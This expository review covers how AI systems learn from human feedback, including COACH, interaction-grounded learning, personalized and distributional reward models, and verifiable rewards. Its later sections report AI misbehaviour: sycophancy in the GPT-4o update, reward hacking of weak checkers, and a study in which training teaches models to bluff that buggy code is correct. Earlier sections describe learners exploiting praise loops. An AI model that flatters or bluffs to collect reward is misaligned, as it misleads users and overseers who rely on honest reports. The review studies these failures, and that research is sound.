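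The proof that COACH converges uses the standard result that expected return rises fastest in the direction of the average of Q(s, a)∇log π(a|s) over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) gives the advantage and doesn't change this average, because the action probabilities in each state always add up to 1, which makes the V(s) terms cancel. Feedback equal to the advantage therefore moves the policy, on average, in the direction that raises expected return. With suitable step sizes, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it, though a very different policy might be better.

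A trainer can't see the robot's policy and has to judge it from what the robot does. People appear to be good at this. In the experiment with the improving dog, Ho and colleagues found that people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ability the researchers had programmed. But the experiment also suggests that people don't turn that impression into numbers proportional to the advantage.

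### How the algorithms compare

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH and TAMER in a simulated grid alongside Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by adding up rewards. Software supplied three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Good | Sometimes failed | Poor at first |
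| The same, plus 1 for each correct move | Poor, because of loops | Best | Good |
| Advantage | Mostly poor | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH did poorly with the task reward because it applied each piece of feedback only to the latest move. It learned reasonable behavior when the researchers added an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent moves that lets feedback also affect earlier ones. The test used a simplified version of TAMER that added up feedback instead of predicting it, so its results may not apply to the full method.

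One of the researchers also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviors, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the other two, which the trainer built up in stages. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a large reward that covered the whole approach. Someone who knew the algorithm less well might not have thought of this strategy.

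*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Its agents learned two tasks in Minecraft from raw images, with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback and 10 to 15 minutes of training. The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved, but they were two of the paper's authors, so this is weak evidence about how other people give feedback.

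To learn from so little feedback, their version stores each response and uses it many times. This is in tension with COACH's premise that feedback depends on what the agent is currently doing. The method corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but it doesn't change the stored feedback. If a supervisor praised the yard when the robot was still crossing puddles, that +1 would keep pushing the robot toward the yard after it had learned to take the hall.

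Comparisons of two moves from the same place are less likely to go out of date as the robot's behavior changes. The yard's advantage is 0.81 lower than the hall's whether the robot usually uses the wet floor (2.29 against 3.10) or the hall (−0.81 against 0). The robot's usual behavior sets the same zero point for both advantages, so the zero point cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In a longer task, the difference would still depend somewhat on the robot's behavior because Q also reflects what the robot does after the move.

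### Trainers with other habits

COACH's guarantee applies when feedback equals the advantage or the action value under the current policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) accept the original argument for advantage feedback, but show that COACH can settle on a worse policy when a trainer instead gives the immediate reward for each move or simply marks it as right (1) or wrong (0).

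This is because COACH has no discount factor. In the paper's example, one choice brings an immediate reward of 10, and the other brings 4 now and 10 a step later. The second is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH will always choose it.

Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and applies each piece of feedback to every move the agent has made since the episode began:

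θ ← θ + αγᵗ f e

where e is the sum of ∇log π for those moves. If the feedback is the immediate reward, the updates over a whole trip then credit each move with the discounted return that followed it, as a standard policy-gradient method does. If the feedback is the advantage, E-COACH also credits early moves for the advantages of later ones. This does no harm, because those later advantages average zero.

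The proof for right-or-wrong feedback has a gap that matters in practice. It assumes that an agent following the target policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + … forever, which adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9. Any wrong move loses one of these terms, so the target policy is best. But if the trip and the praise both end at the shelf, the correct route earns only 2.71 and the loop earns 5.74. E-COACH would then favor the loop because it credits a backward step with the praise that follows, while the original COACH without a trace would not.

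Shah and colleagues' own tests complicate the case against treating feedback as reward. In a 10-by-10 grid, Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, including advantages, which change as the agent learns. They argue that advantages work because they still indicate which way a value estimate should move, but they leave open whether Q-learning converges in general.

### Feedback as a message

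COACH changes what feedback measures, while Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) make a broader claim in *Social is special* about why people give it. They argue that praise and punishment work best as communication about an action's value, which the learner can adopt as its own estimate. A child can learn from a parent's smile that something is worth doing, even if the child doesn't value the smile itself.

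Their first argument is about what happens when the teacher leaves. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If praise is her reward, sharing should lose its value once he is no longer there to give it. If she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she has no reason to change her mind when he is gone. She may later discover the benefits for herself, such as lasting friendships, or come to enjoy sharing for its own sake.

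The second argument is that a message lets the learner draw inferences that a reward doesn't. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny knife on the kitchen counter, and his mother scolds him. As a punishment, the scolding applies only to climbing on the chair, but as a message about value, it also implies something about the next steps in his plan, because climbing on the chair wouldn't have a low value if it led to something good. He can infer that he should avoid the knife before he ever touches it.

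This requires the child to work out what the mother has in mind. *Social is special* offers evidence that children can make such inferences, but most of it comes from studies of imitation. In one, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what the adult had intended, though they had never seen it done. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with praise and punishment, and call the evidence circumstantial.

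The claim that feedback is a message also doesn't explain why feedback should depend on the learner's policy. Sharing toys is as valuable on the hundredth day as on the first, so a teacher who reported its value faithfully would never taper off the praise. One possible explanation is that people don't usually tell a listener what the listener already knows. Psychologists have found that learners take this into account, and can interpret praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one when they believe the teacher knows how able they are.

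### Teachers who won't change their methods

If people mean their feedback as a reward, they should change it when a learner starts to exploit it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three experiments with 180 people each. In the first two, a dog again had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the third, a four-year-old boy had to walk along a wood floor to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. This time the learners, which ran on six different algorithms, responded to the feedback. Two of the algorithms treated it as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind, and the other four maximized it as reward.

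People taught the first two the whole task. The reward maximizers learned to stay on the path but often walked back and forth along it to collect praise instead of finishing the task. Their teachers saw this over ten training days but didn't cut the praise any faster than the other teachers. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The results for the boy were similar overall.

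The researchers also checked that the task was possible. A simulated teacher taught all six algorithms by punishing steps backward or into the garden and giving a large reward only at the house. So feedback designed as an incentive would have worked better here, even with learners that treated it as a message, but people didn't design their feedback that way.

Positive cycles were about equally common in physical and verbal feedback. In a separate experiment, they appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who could use only physical feedback, from shocks to biscuits, and 35 of the 40 who could use only words. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* similarly reports that people expect harmless punishments with a clear message to be as effective as harmful ones. Both results concern what teachers do or expect, and a real dog may still respond to a biscuit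 mainly as a reward.

Feedback also doesn't always evaluate the action. In the original experiment with 39 people, one group of 16 praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. An algorithm that treats praise as meaning "correct move" would misinterpret their feedback.

### Where reward still works

Treating feedback as reward has sometimes worked with real people. Pilarski's group used it to train a controller for a prosthetic arm, and an earlier agent, COBOT, learned how to behave in an online chat room from many users' feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues count both as partial successes, but *Social is special*, which shares several authors with their paper, cites the COBOT work as an example of agents unlearning what people had taught them.

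These cases are compatible with the argument if the two readings of feedback often lead to the same behavior. Ho and colleagues point out that the readings must agree on behavior when the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, because the learner has no later praise to return for. *Social is special* adds a case where a reward is useful in itself. If a beehive is usually empty but occasionally full of angry bees, a mild scolding on every visit teaches a child the hive's average danger faster than experience would.

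Algorithms can also benefit from feedback even when they ignore how it depends on the policy. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people judge moves in recorded games of Pac-Man, and treated each judgment as evidence that the move was good or bad, with a 70 percent chance of being right. Combined with the game's own score, these judgments helped a learner more than those of a program that judged moves by one winning strategy. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games was 462 with people's judgments, 444 with the program's and 426 with neither. The program marked moves as wrong if they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people often accepted them. But the recordings did not change in response to feedback, so people could not adjust their judgments as the learner improved.

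Even in single-choice tasks, treating feedback as a numerical reward can waste information. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats that approached a field from different sides. Each rat was a separate choice, so the dog could not collect extra reward by repeating a loop of actions. An algorithm that treated feedback as evidence about the correct action learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions. Two that averaged feedback as a numerical reward did so in 17 and 19 percent. One of those two ignored silence and the other counted it as zero, but 125 of the 227 trainers in the studies usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after wrong ones, so their silence was evidence that a move was wrong.

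## How can a learner read reactions that vary with person and situation?

An algorithm can learn from a trainer's silence only if it knows when that trainer tends to stay silent. It also needs to know how the trainer uses words. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns supervising the warehouse robot, and both want it to use the hall. Ana says "fine" when she is satisfied and "okay" when she isn't, while Ben uses the two words the other way around. A robot that counts every "fine" as a reward will please Ana and annoy Ben. Here the feedback differs because the trainers use words differently, whereas the dog trainers' feedback changed with the robot's progress.

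Companies that recommend news, videos or products face this problem on a large scale, because most users never rate anything and the companies have to rely on clicks and viewing times. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, collect evidence that the same signal can mean different things. In one study, readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 percent of the time. In another, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, which matters because a click from someone who clicks on everything is weak evidence of satisfaction.

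### Learning without seeing a reward

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked whether a learner could work out for itself what reactions mean. The learner sees a situation, takes an action and observes a reaction, such as a word, a gesture or a brain signal. It never observes the action's reward, which is 1 for success or 0 for failure. A prosthetic arm adapting to its user's brain signals would be in this position. The learner has to find a policy and a *decoder* that turns reactions into estimated rewards, both at the same time.

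It can't just look for the policy and decoder with the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that treats every reaction as a success would always win. Xie and colleagues instead look for the pair that does best compared with acting at random. If reactions depend only on the hidden reward, this advantage over random action equals

[V(π) − V(random)] × [average decoded reward after success − average decoded reward after failure]

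where V is a policy's true success rate. Two very different pairs can make this product large. With one good route out of three, random choice succeeds a third of the time. The best policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 1/3) × 1 = 0.67. A policy that always fails, combined with a decoder that has success and failure backward, scores (0 − 1/3) × (−1) = 0.33. The learner finds the right pair because 0.67 is larger. With only two routes, one good and one bad, both pairs would score 0.5 and nothing would separate them.

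To test the method, the researchers had a program identify handwritten digits. It received a picture of a one after each correct answer and a picture of a zero after each wrong answer, but it was not told which picture meant correct. It reached 82 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for a learner that received the actual reward and 91 percent for one that received the correct labels.

The program could have solved this task by sorting the pictures into two piles, but sorting doesn't work in general. Suppose success always produces a picture of a seven, and failure produces any of the other nine digits with equal probability. A program that guesses at random is right one time in ten, so it sees every digit equally often. It can't tell from the pictures alone that seven is special, and can find out only by checking how the pictures change with its actions.

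### What else a reaction can depend on

The 2021 method uses the same decoder for everyone, so it fails with Ana and Ben. If each supervises half of the trips, a robot that always takes the same route hears "fine" half of the time. It can hear "fine" on every trip by taking the hall for Ana and the wet floor for Ben, but then it always disappoints Ben.

Reactions can also depend on the action. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) uses the motivating example of a person in a brain scanner who imagines a number while a computer displays its guess. The scan reflects both the number on the screen and the person's response to a match or mismatch. In a simpler version of the problem, the reaction to a wrong guess is the guessed digit itself, and the reaction to a correct guess is the next digit. A reaction of four could therefore follow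 either a correct guess of three or a wrong guess of four. The learner can resolve this ambiguity by learning a separate decoder for each action.

Even with separate decoders, the learner can't tell which reaction signals success. Every environment has a mirror image in which successes and failures are swapped, and so are people's reactions to them. Both produce the same data, so the learner needs outside knowledge to choose between them, for example that a computer guessing at random is wrong more often than right.

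Maghakian and colleagues were the first to let the reaction depend on the person. They assume that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content.

| Version | The reaction depends on the hidden reward and | Supervisors it can handle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | Nothing else | All use the same words |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | The action | All use the same words, which may change from route to route |
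| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | The person or situation | Each has their own words and uses them for every route |

None of these versions covers someone who, unlike anyone else, says "fine" sincerely about the hall and sarcastically about the yard. Maghakian and colleagues point out that the problem becomes intractable when there is no limit on how reactions can depend on both the person and the action.

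### Working backward from the reaction

If each person reacts in their own way, the learner can't interpret one person's reactions by comparing them with another's. Maghakian and colleagues solve this by using the person and the reaction to predict which action the learner had just taken.

Suppose Ben is supervising, the robot picks each of the three routes a third of the time, and only the hall satisfies him. Looking back over many trips, the robot finds the following:

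| Ben's word | Hall | Wet floor | Yard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Okay" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Fine" | 0% | 50% | 50% |

"Okay" always follows the same route, while "fine" follows each of the other two equally often. If success is rare, the word that follows only one route must signal success. With Ana the two rows swap places, so the robot learns that she means the opposite by the same words.

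The general formula allows routes that succeed only some of the time. Let f(a) be the chance that action a succeeds, K the number of actions and F the sum of f over all of them. If the learner chose its action at random, the probability that it had taken action a is

f(a) / F after a success, and [1 − f(a)] / (K − F) after a failure

In the example, f is 1 for the hall and 0 for the others, so F = 1. A success gives the hall a probability of 1/1, and a failure gives each of the other routes 1/2.

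Suppose Ben is happy with both the hall and the yard and dislikes only the wet floor. He uses his word for success after two routes and his word for failure only after the wet floor. The table has the same pattern as before, so the robot would decide that the wet floor is the only good route. This is why success has to be rarer than failure. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) requires F to be less than K/2, which for three routes means less than 1.5. The best action must also succeed often enough that its probability after a success exceeds any probability a failure could produce.

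The restriction burdens users because the robot has to act at random to collect this data, and the method works only if random actions usually disappoint people.

When outcomes involve luck, the decoder underestimates the reward of some actions. Say the hall satisfies Ben 80 percent of the time, the yard 20 percent and the wet floor 10 percent, so F is 1.1. After a success, the probability is 0.73 for the hall and 0.18 for the yard. The decoder counts a trip as a success only if the probability of the route taken reaches a threshold, here 0.73, so it counts all of the hall's successes and none of the yard's. This error is harmless because it never lowers the estimate for the best action, so a policy that maximizes the estimated reward also maximizes the true reward.

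But a strict threshold is sensitive to small errors. If limited data leads the robot to estimate 0.72 instead of 0.73, it no longer counts any success in the hall. Zhang's group replaced the threshold with a ramp, which in this example would rise from 0 at a probability of 0.63 to 1 at 0.73. With the ramp, they proved that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), the first such guarantee for reactions that depend on the person. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so a thousand times as many rounds reduces it by a factor of about ten.

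In their test with handwritten digits, the meaning of the reaction depended on the image. A correct answer produced the digit after the true one, and a wrong answer produced the digit before it, so a four meant success if the image showed a three and failure if it showed a five. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3 percent accuracy with the ramp and 89.4 percent with the threshold. The difference is well within the variation between their four runs, so the main support for the ramp is the proof.

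### Delight, anger and indifference

Two outcomes turned out to be too few for real recommendations. People ignore most of what they see, so delight and anger are both rare, and a decoder that treats rare reactions as good can end up favoring recommendations that make people angry.

Maghakian and colleagues saw this happen with data from an image recommendation service that has hundreds of millions of users. They compared their method with the service's existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The version with two outcomes increased dislikes by about 34 percent. A second version added a third outcome, indifference, and the outside knowledge that pressing the dislike button is always bad. It matched the existing system without the hand-designed reward. It also got fewer dislikes, and slightly more clicks, than a system trained to maximize clicks.

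Their simulations test the Ana-and-Ben problem more directly. In one, 100 simulated users reacted with 100 different words, and half the users meant the opposite of what the other half did. The algorithm sorted the users and the words into the right groups. In another simulation, based on 2016 Facebook posts, it served readers of five news outlets about equally well. A system that rewarded comments, as Facebook once did to encourage "meaningful social interactions", made readers of three of the outlets more dissatisfied. But the researchers had to estimate readers' true satisfaction from the posts' reaction counts, so this result depends partly on how they interpreted the reactions.

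### One reaction after several steps

A chatbot may ask a question, search for information and draft an answer before the user reacts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) extends the method to such tasks. The hidden reward is still 1 or 0, and it arrives only at the end. The reaction may depend on the person, the final state and the reward, but not on the path to that state. Each action must also have the same effects for everyone.

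Suppose a task has several steps, and the robot sometimes ends up in a blocked aisle where nothing it does makes any difference. Ben's words there are unrelated to its actions, so looking back at the actions can't show whether he is always satisfied or never satisfied, and the robot can't decide whether to avoid the aisle. The researchers assume that the designer supplies the value of all such states. For a chatbot stuck on "I don't know", that value could reasonably be zero.

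The algorithm first learns how to reach each final state that it can reach reliably. It then tries random actions in those states to learn what the reactions mean, and uses the decoded rewards to improve its whole policy. The extra exploration needed to reach the final states raises the upper bound on regret from about T^(2/3), for a single step, to about T^(3/4). With the higher bound, running a thousand times as many episodes reduces the bound on average loss by a factor of only 5.6.

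In a simulated three-step task, the reaction equaled the reward for 70 percent of episodes and was its exact opposite for the rest, depending on the context. The algorithm reached an average reward of about 0.7, where the best possible is 0.729 and choosing at random would yield about 0.02. In the second test, which used about 3,700 restaurant and movie bookings, the agent chose a clarifying question and then a booking. A language model wrote the wrong options. The agent's average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1.

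These results don't cover a user who gets the right table but is irritated by being asked four questions along the way, because the method assumes that reactions don't depend on the path.

When people react in full sentences, the learner may not need to work out what their reactions mean from scratch. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also hides the reward, but assumes that the learner can check whether a possible explanation of the task is consistent with what a person said. Suppose an agent must find a five-step solution with ten options at each step. If it learns only whether the whole solution is correct, the difficulty is on the order of 10⁵ (100,000). If someone points out the first wrong step, the difficulty falls to about 10 × 5 = 50, and if they also correct that step, to about 5. The learner benefits only if it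 understands the feedback, and Ben's "fine" would mislead it unless the explanations it considers include his habits.

### What pooled judgments compute

A recommendation system has a record of which user is reacting, but most reward models for chatbots are trained on the judgments of many annotators without any record of who made which judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received.

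A model trained on pooled judgments may not learn how much people value each answer on average, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US program for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes, and leaving out the grant is worth 1 to each of them because it saves a little reading. The other 20 percent have low incomes, and mentioning the grant is worth 10 to each of them. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and leaving it out is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But 80 percent of comparisons favor leaving it out, so a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula will score that answer higher, by log 4 or about 1.4, and the chatbot will learn not to mention the grant.

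The model doesn't simply follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if annotators compare every pair of options equally often, the model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. Borda count is also a well-known voting rule, and it can disagree with both the majority and the average value. Suppose 60 percent of the warehouse's supervisors strongly prefer the hall, while the other 40 percent work in the hall and want the robot anywhere else:

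| Route | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Yard | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Wet floor | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The hall has the highest average value, and most supervisors prefer it to either alternative. The reward model still ranks the yard first, because the yard wins every comparison with the wet floor. Without those comparisons, the model would rank the hall first.

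Annotators who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60 percent claim to prefer the wet floor to the yard, the yard's share of wins falls to 40 percent and the hall moves into first place.

No algorithm can fix this with comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average value, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. When the disagreement is just noise that affects all options equally, the ranking does match the averages. Whether averages are the right target is also debatable. Using them would help the low-income students, but it would also give great influence to anyone with extreme preferences.

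### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer, for example a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is then

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. A large σ indicates that people judge the answer by different standards. It doesn't shrink to zero with more data, as uncertainty from a small sample would.

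One test used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. When the model was trained on only one kind of judgment, differences between answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. When it was trained on both, the figure dropped to 53 percent, a sign that the input lacked relevant information.

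A developer can use the distribution to be cautious, by ranking answers by a score near the bottom of each distribution instead of by the average. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe and one harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. The more successful of two distributional models preferred it 32 percent of the time when answers were ranked by average score, but only 13 percent when they were ranked by the low score. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66 percent with either ranking, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking, which requires a predicted distribution. These figures describe the reward models' own rankings, and a chatbot trained with these models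 might behave differently.

Caution is less useful to the students. A wide range of scores for the answer about grants would alert the developer to a disagreement, but a cautious chatbot would probably avoid giving that answer to anyone. For the chatbot to mention the grant only to students who need it, the reward model needs some information about the user.

### Reward models for one person

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes three ways to build a reward model that fits individual users. The first adds information about the user, such as a short profile or earlier choices, to the input of a shared model. The second gives each user some parameters of their own. The third, which the paper proposes, trains a shared starting point that can adapt to a new user from only a few examples. New users are the hardest case for all three because nobody has yet collected their judgments.

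It is hard to tell how well personalized models work. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict people's ratings of personalized answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reward models were small, but much larger models acting as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about the same at best. Part of the problem is the ratings themselves, because even trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The paper argues that the person an answer is meant for should ideally be the one to judge it.

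*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can judge answers by a particular user's criteria instead of general ratings. Each test pair contains one answer that follows those criteria and one that violates them. Scores on this benchmark were significantly better than scores on earlier ones at predicting how well a reward model would work for selecting answers or training a model to write them. The test requires a written description of what the user wants, which a deployed system usually lacks.

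Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and learns how each user wants it to behave. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FABLE, a system that chooses whether an agent should consult its memory, look things up or ask questions, and how it should phrase the reply. The user's reaction is a single number for the whole combination of choices. FABLE divides the credit among them, so if a user dislikes being questioned in one combination, it becomes less likely to ask questions in others. It treats the preferences users state at the start as evidence that later reactions can overrule.

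On a benchmark with four kinds of customer-service task, FABLE raised the personalized reward by 0.077 and agreement with users' simulated preferences about length by 0.281. It remained unclear whether it completed more tasks. FABLE treats permissions and required confirmations as fixed limits rather than preferences, which matters for safety because praise cannot teach the agent to skip them.

### When pleasing the user is the reward

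Most of these methods try to estimate the same hidden quantity, the user's satisfaction. An answer can satisfy someone because it is right or because it flatters them, and a perfect decoder of Ben's words would score both answers equally. Personalization could make this worse. Annotators who disagree with each other won't all reward the same opinion, but a reward model trained on one person's reactions can learn which opinions that person likes to hear. Flattering users in this way is known as *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to appear better without improving.

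On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. Within days, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem.

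For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward flattery by 0.2. Any two changes leave the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering one ahead by 0.1.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The company went ahead because users in a trial had rated the new model well. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings the model had trained on. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the trial.

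The episode is good evidence that user ratings can be a dangerous reward, but weaker evidence about how much of the damage they did. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. Memory is the only change on its list that involves personalization, and the company didn't say how much it contributed. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

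OpenAI chose to keep learning from users but to give much more weight to their long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalization through settings that let people control how ChatGPT behaves. Users choose settings deliberately, and someone who would give a flattering answer a thumbs-up might still ask for blunt criticism.

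## Can programs, other models or the model itself supply the evaluation?

A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone. For some tasks, a program can check something closer to what the user needed, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. Where no program can do this, developers often have another language model judge the answers, and some researchers have trained models on signals the models produce themselves. With all of these methods, people don't have to rate answers one by one, but they still decide what counts as good, usually at an earlier stage where their role is harder to see.

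### Rewards from a checker

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the model's response. Each prompt has a reference, such as the known answer to a math problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. The model writes several responses, and the program checks each one against the reference and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, combined such rewards with GRPO and made the method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on verifiable rewards. These rewards need few resources and no annotators, and they seemed harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

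The reward measures agreement with the reference, so it depends on whoever wrote the reference and decided what it should cover. A scanner that gives the warehouse robot a reward of 1 when the right box reaches the shelf measures delivery. It doesn't account for puddles because nobody included them. Even computer-checked mathematics has this limit. Lean, a language for formal proofs, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

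### Right answers rejected, wrong answers passed

The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares text will reject one if the key contains the other. Most errors made by programs that check math answers are of this kind. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The second audit also found a checker that accepted any answer off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

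Software tests tend to err the other way, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that nobody tested. When an automated attacker was allowed repeated attempts at tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for software repair, it found a wrong repair that passed the tests in 28.5 percent of them.

Suppose a checker rejects 10 percent of correct answers and passes 2 percent of wrong ones, at random. Correct answers then earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.02. GRPO compares answers with their group's average, so what matters is the gap:

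J = 1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of right answers rejected)

Here J is 0.88, so training pushes in the right direction at 88 percent of full strength. If J is 0, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and below 0 it favors wrong answers.

Some models still learn when the gap is very small. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. With accurate rewards it reached 75.9 percent. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, which the formula doesn't predict. The formula also assumes that errors are random, but errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, even when they are rare at first.

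### Scoring the answer or the steps

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Outcome scoring* looks only at the final answer, so it gives full marks. *Process scoring* rates each step and would catch the mistake. If another solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, process scoring also gives credit for the nine sound steps, while outcome scoring gives the solution 0, the same score as one with no sound steps.

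Process reward models learn from labeled steps. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used dataset, are wrong. A process reward model can also respond to wording instead of logic. When researchers trained a language model against one and then rephrased the language model's responses, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared.

One compromise is to use step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, because GRPO gets no training signal when all the rewards in a group are identical. Otherwise the final answer determines the reward, so the model can earn less reward from steps that merely look good.

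### When bluffing pays

Some verdicts are easier to check than others. Suppose a model has to say whether a short program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm this by running the program. If it answers "correct", tests can't confirm it, because they can miss a bug. Rewarding "correct" whenever the tests find nothing will therefore sometimes reward the model for calling a buggy program correct.

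*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training teaches a model to bluff. One of its programs should compute the nth term of an arithmetic sequence but uses n − 2 where it needs n − 1. For a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it gives 7 as the fifth term instead of 9. A model earns a reward r if it names this input, or a guaranteed b if it answers "correct".

If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

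pr / b > 1

One of the code models found a working counterexample in 73.5 percent of its attempts. If both verdicts pay 1, an attempt earns 0.735 and the bluff earns 1, so training should favor the bluff. Paying 1.5 for a valid counterexample raises the attempt's average to 1.10 and should favor honesty. Across code, logic puzzles and grade-school math, no run above the threshold ended in collapse, meaning honesty of 20 percent or less. (In the math task the safe verdict was "I don't know", and collapse meant giving up on nearly everything.)

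Below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the reward tracked the model's improvement. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. On logic puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the checker bluffed more at first but then recovered, ending 68 to 85 percent honest. All the models trained with the lottery collapsed. Unlike the lottery, the checker gave better attempts more reward, so p could rise above the break-even point before the model stopped trying.

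Raising r without limit doesn't work either. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45 and 52 percent of the time, because the push toward answering "buggy" also affected programs without bugs. A safer approach was to set r high at first and lower it once the model's attempts had improved. With this schedule, models on the harder logic puzzles stayed at least 67 percent honest. Models trained at the same ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent and later recovered to 47 percent at most.

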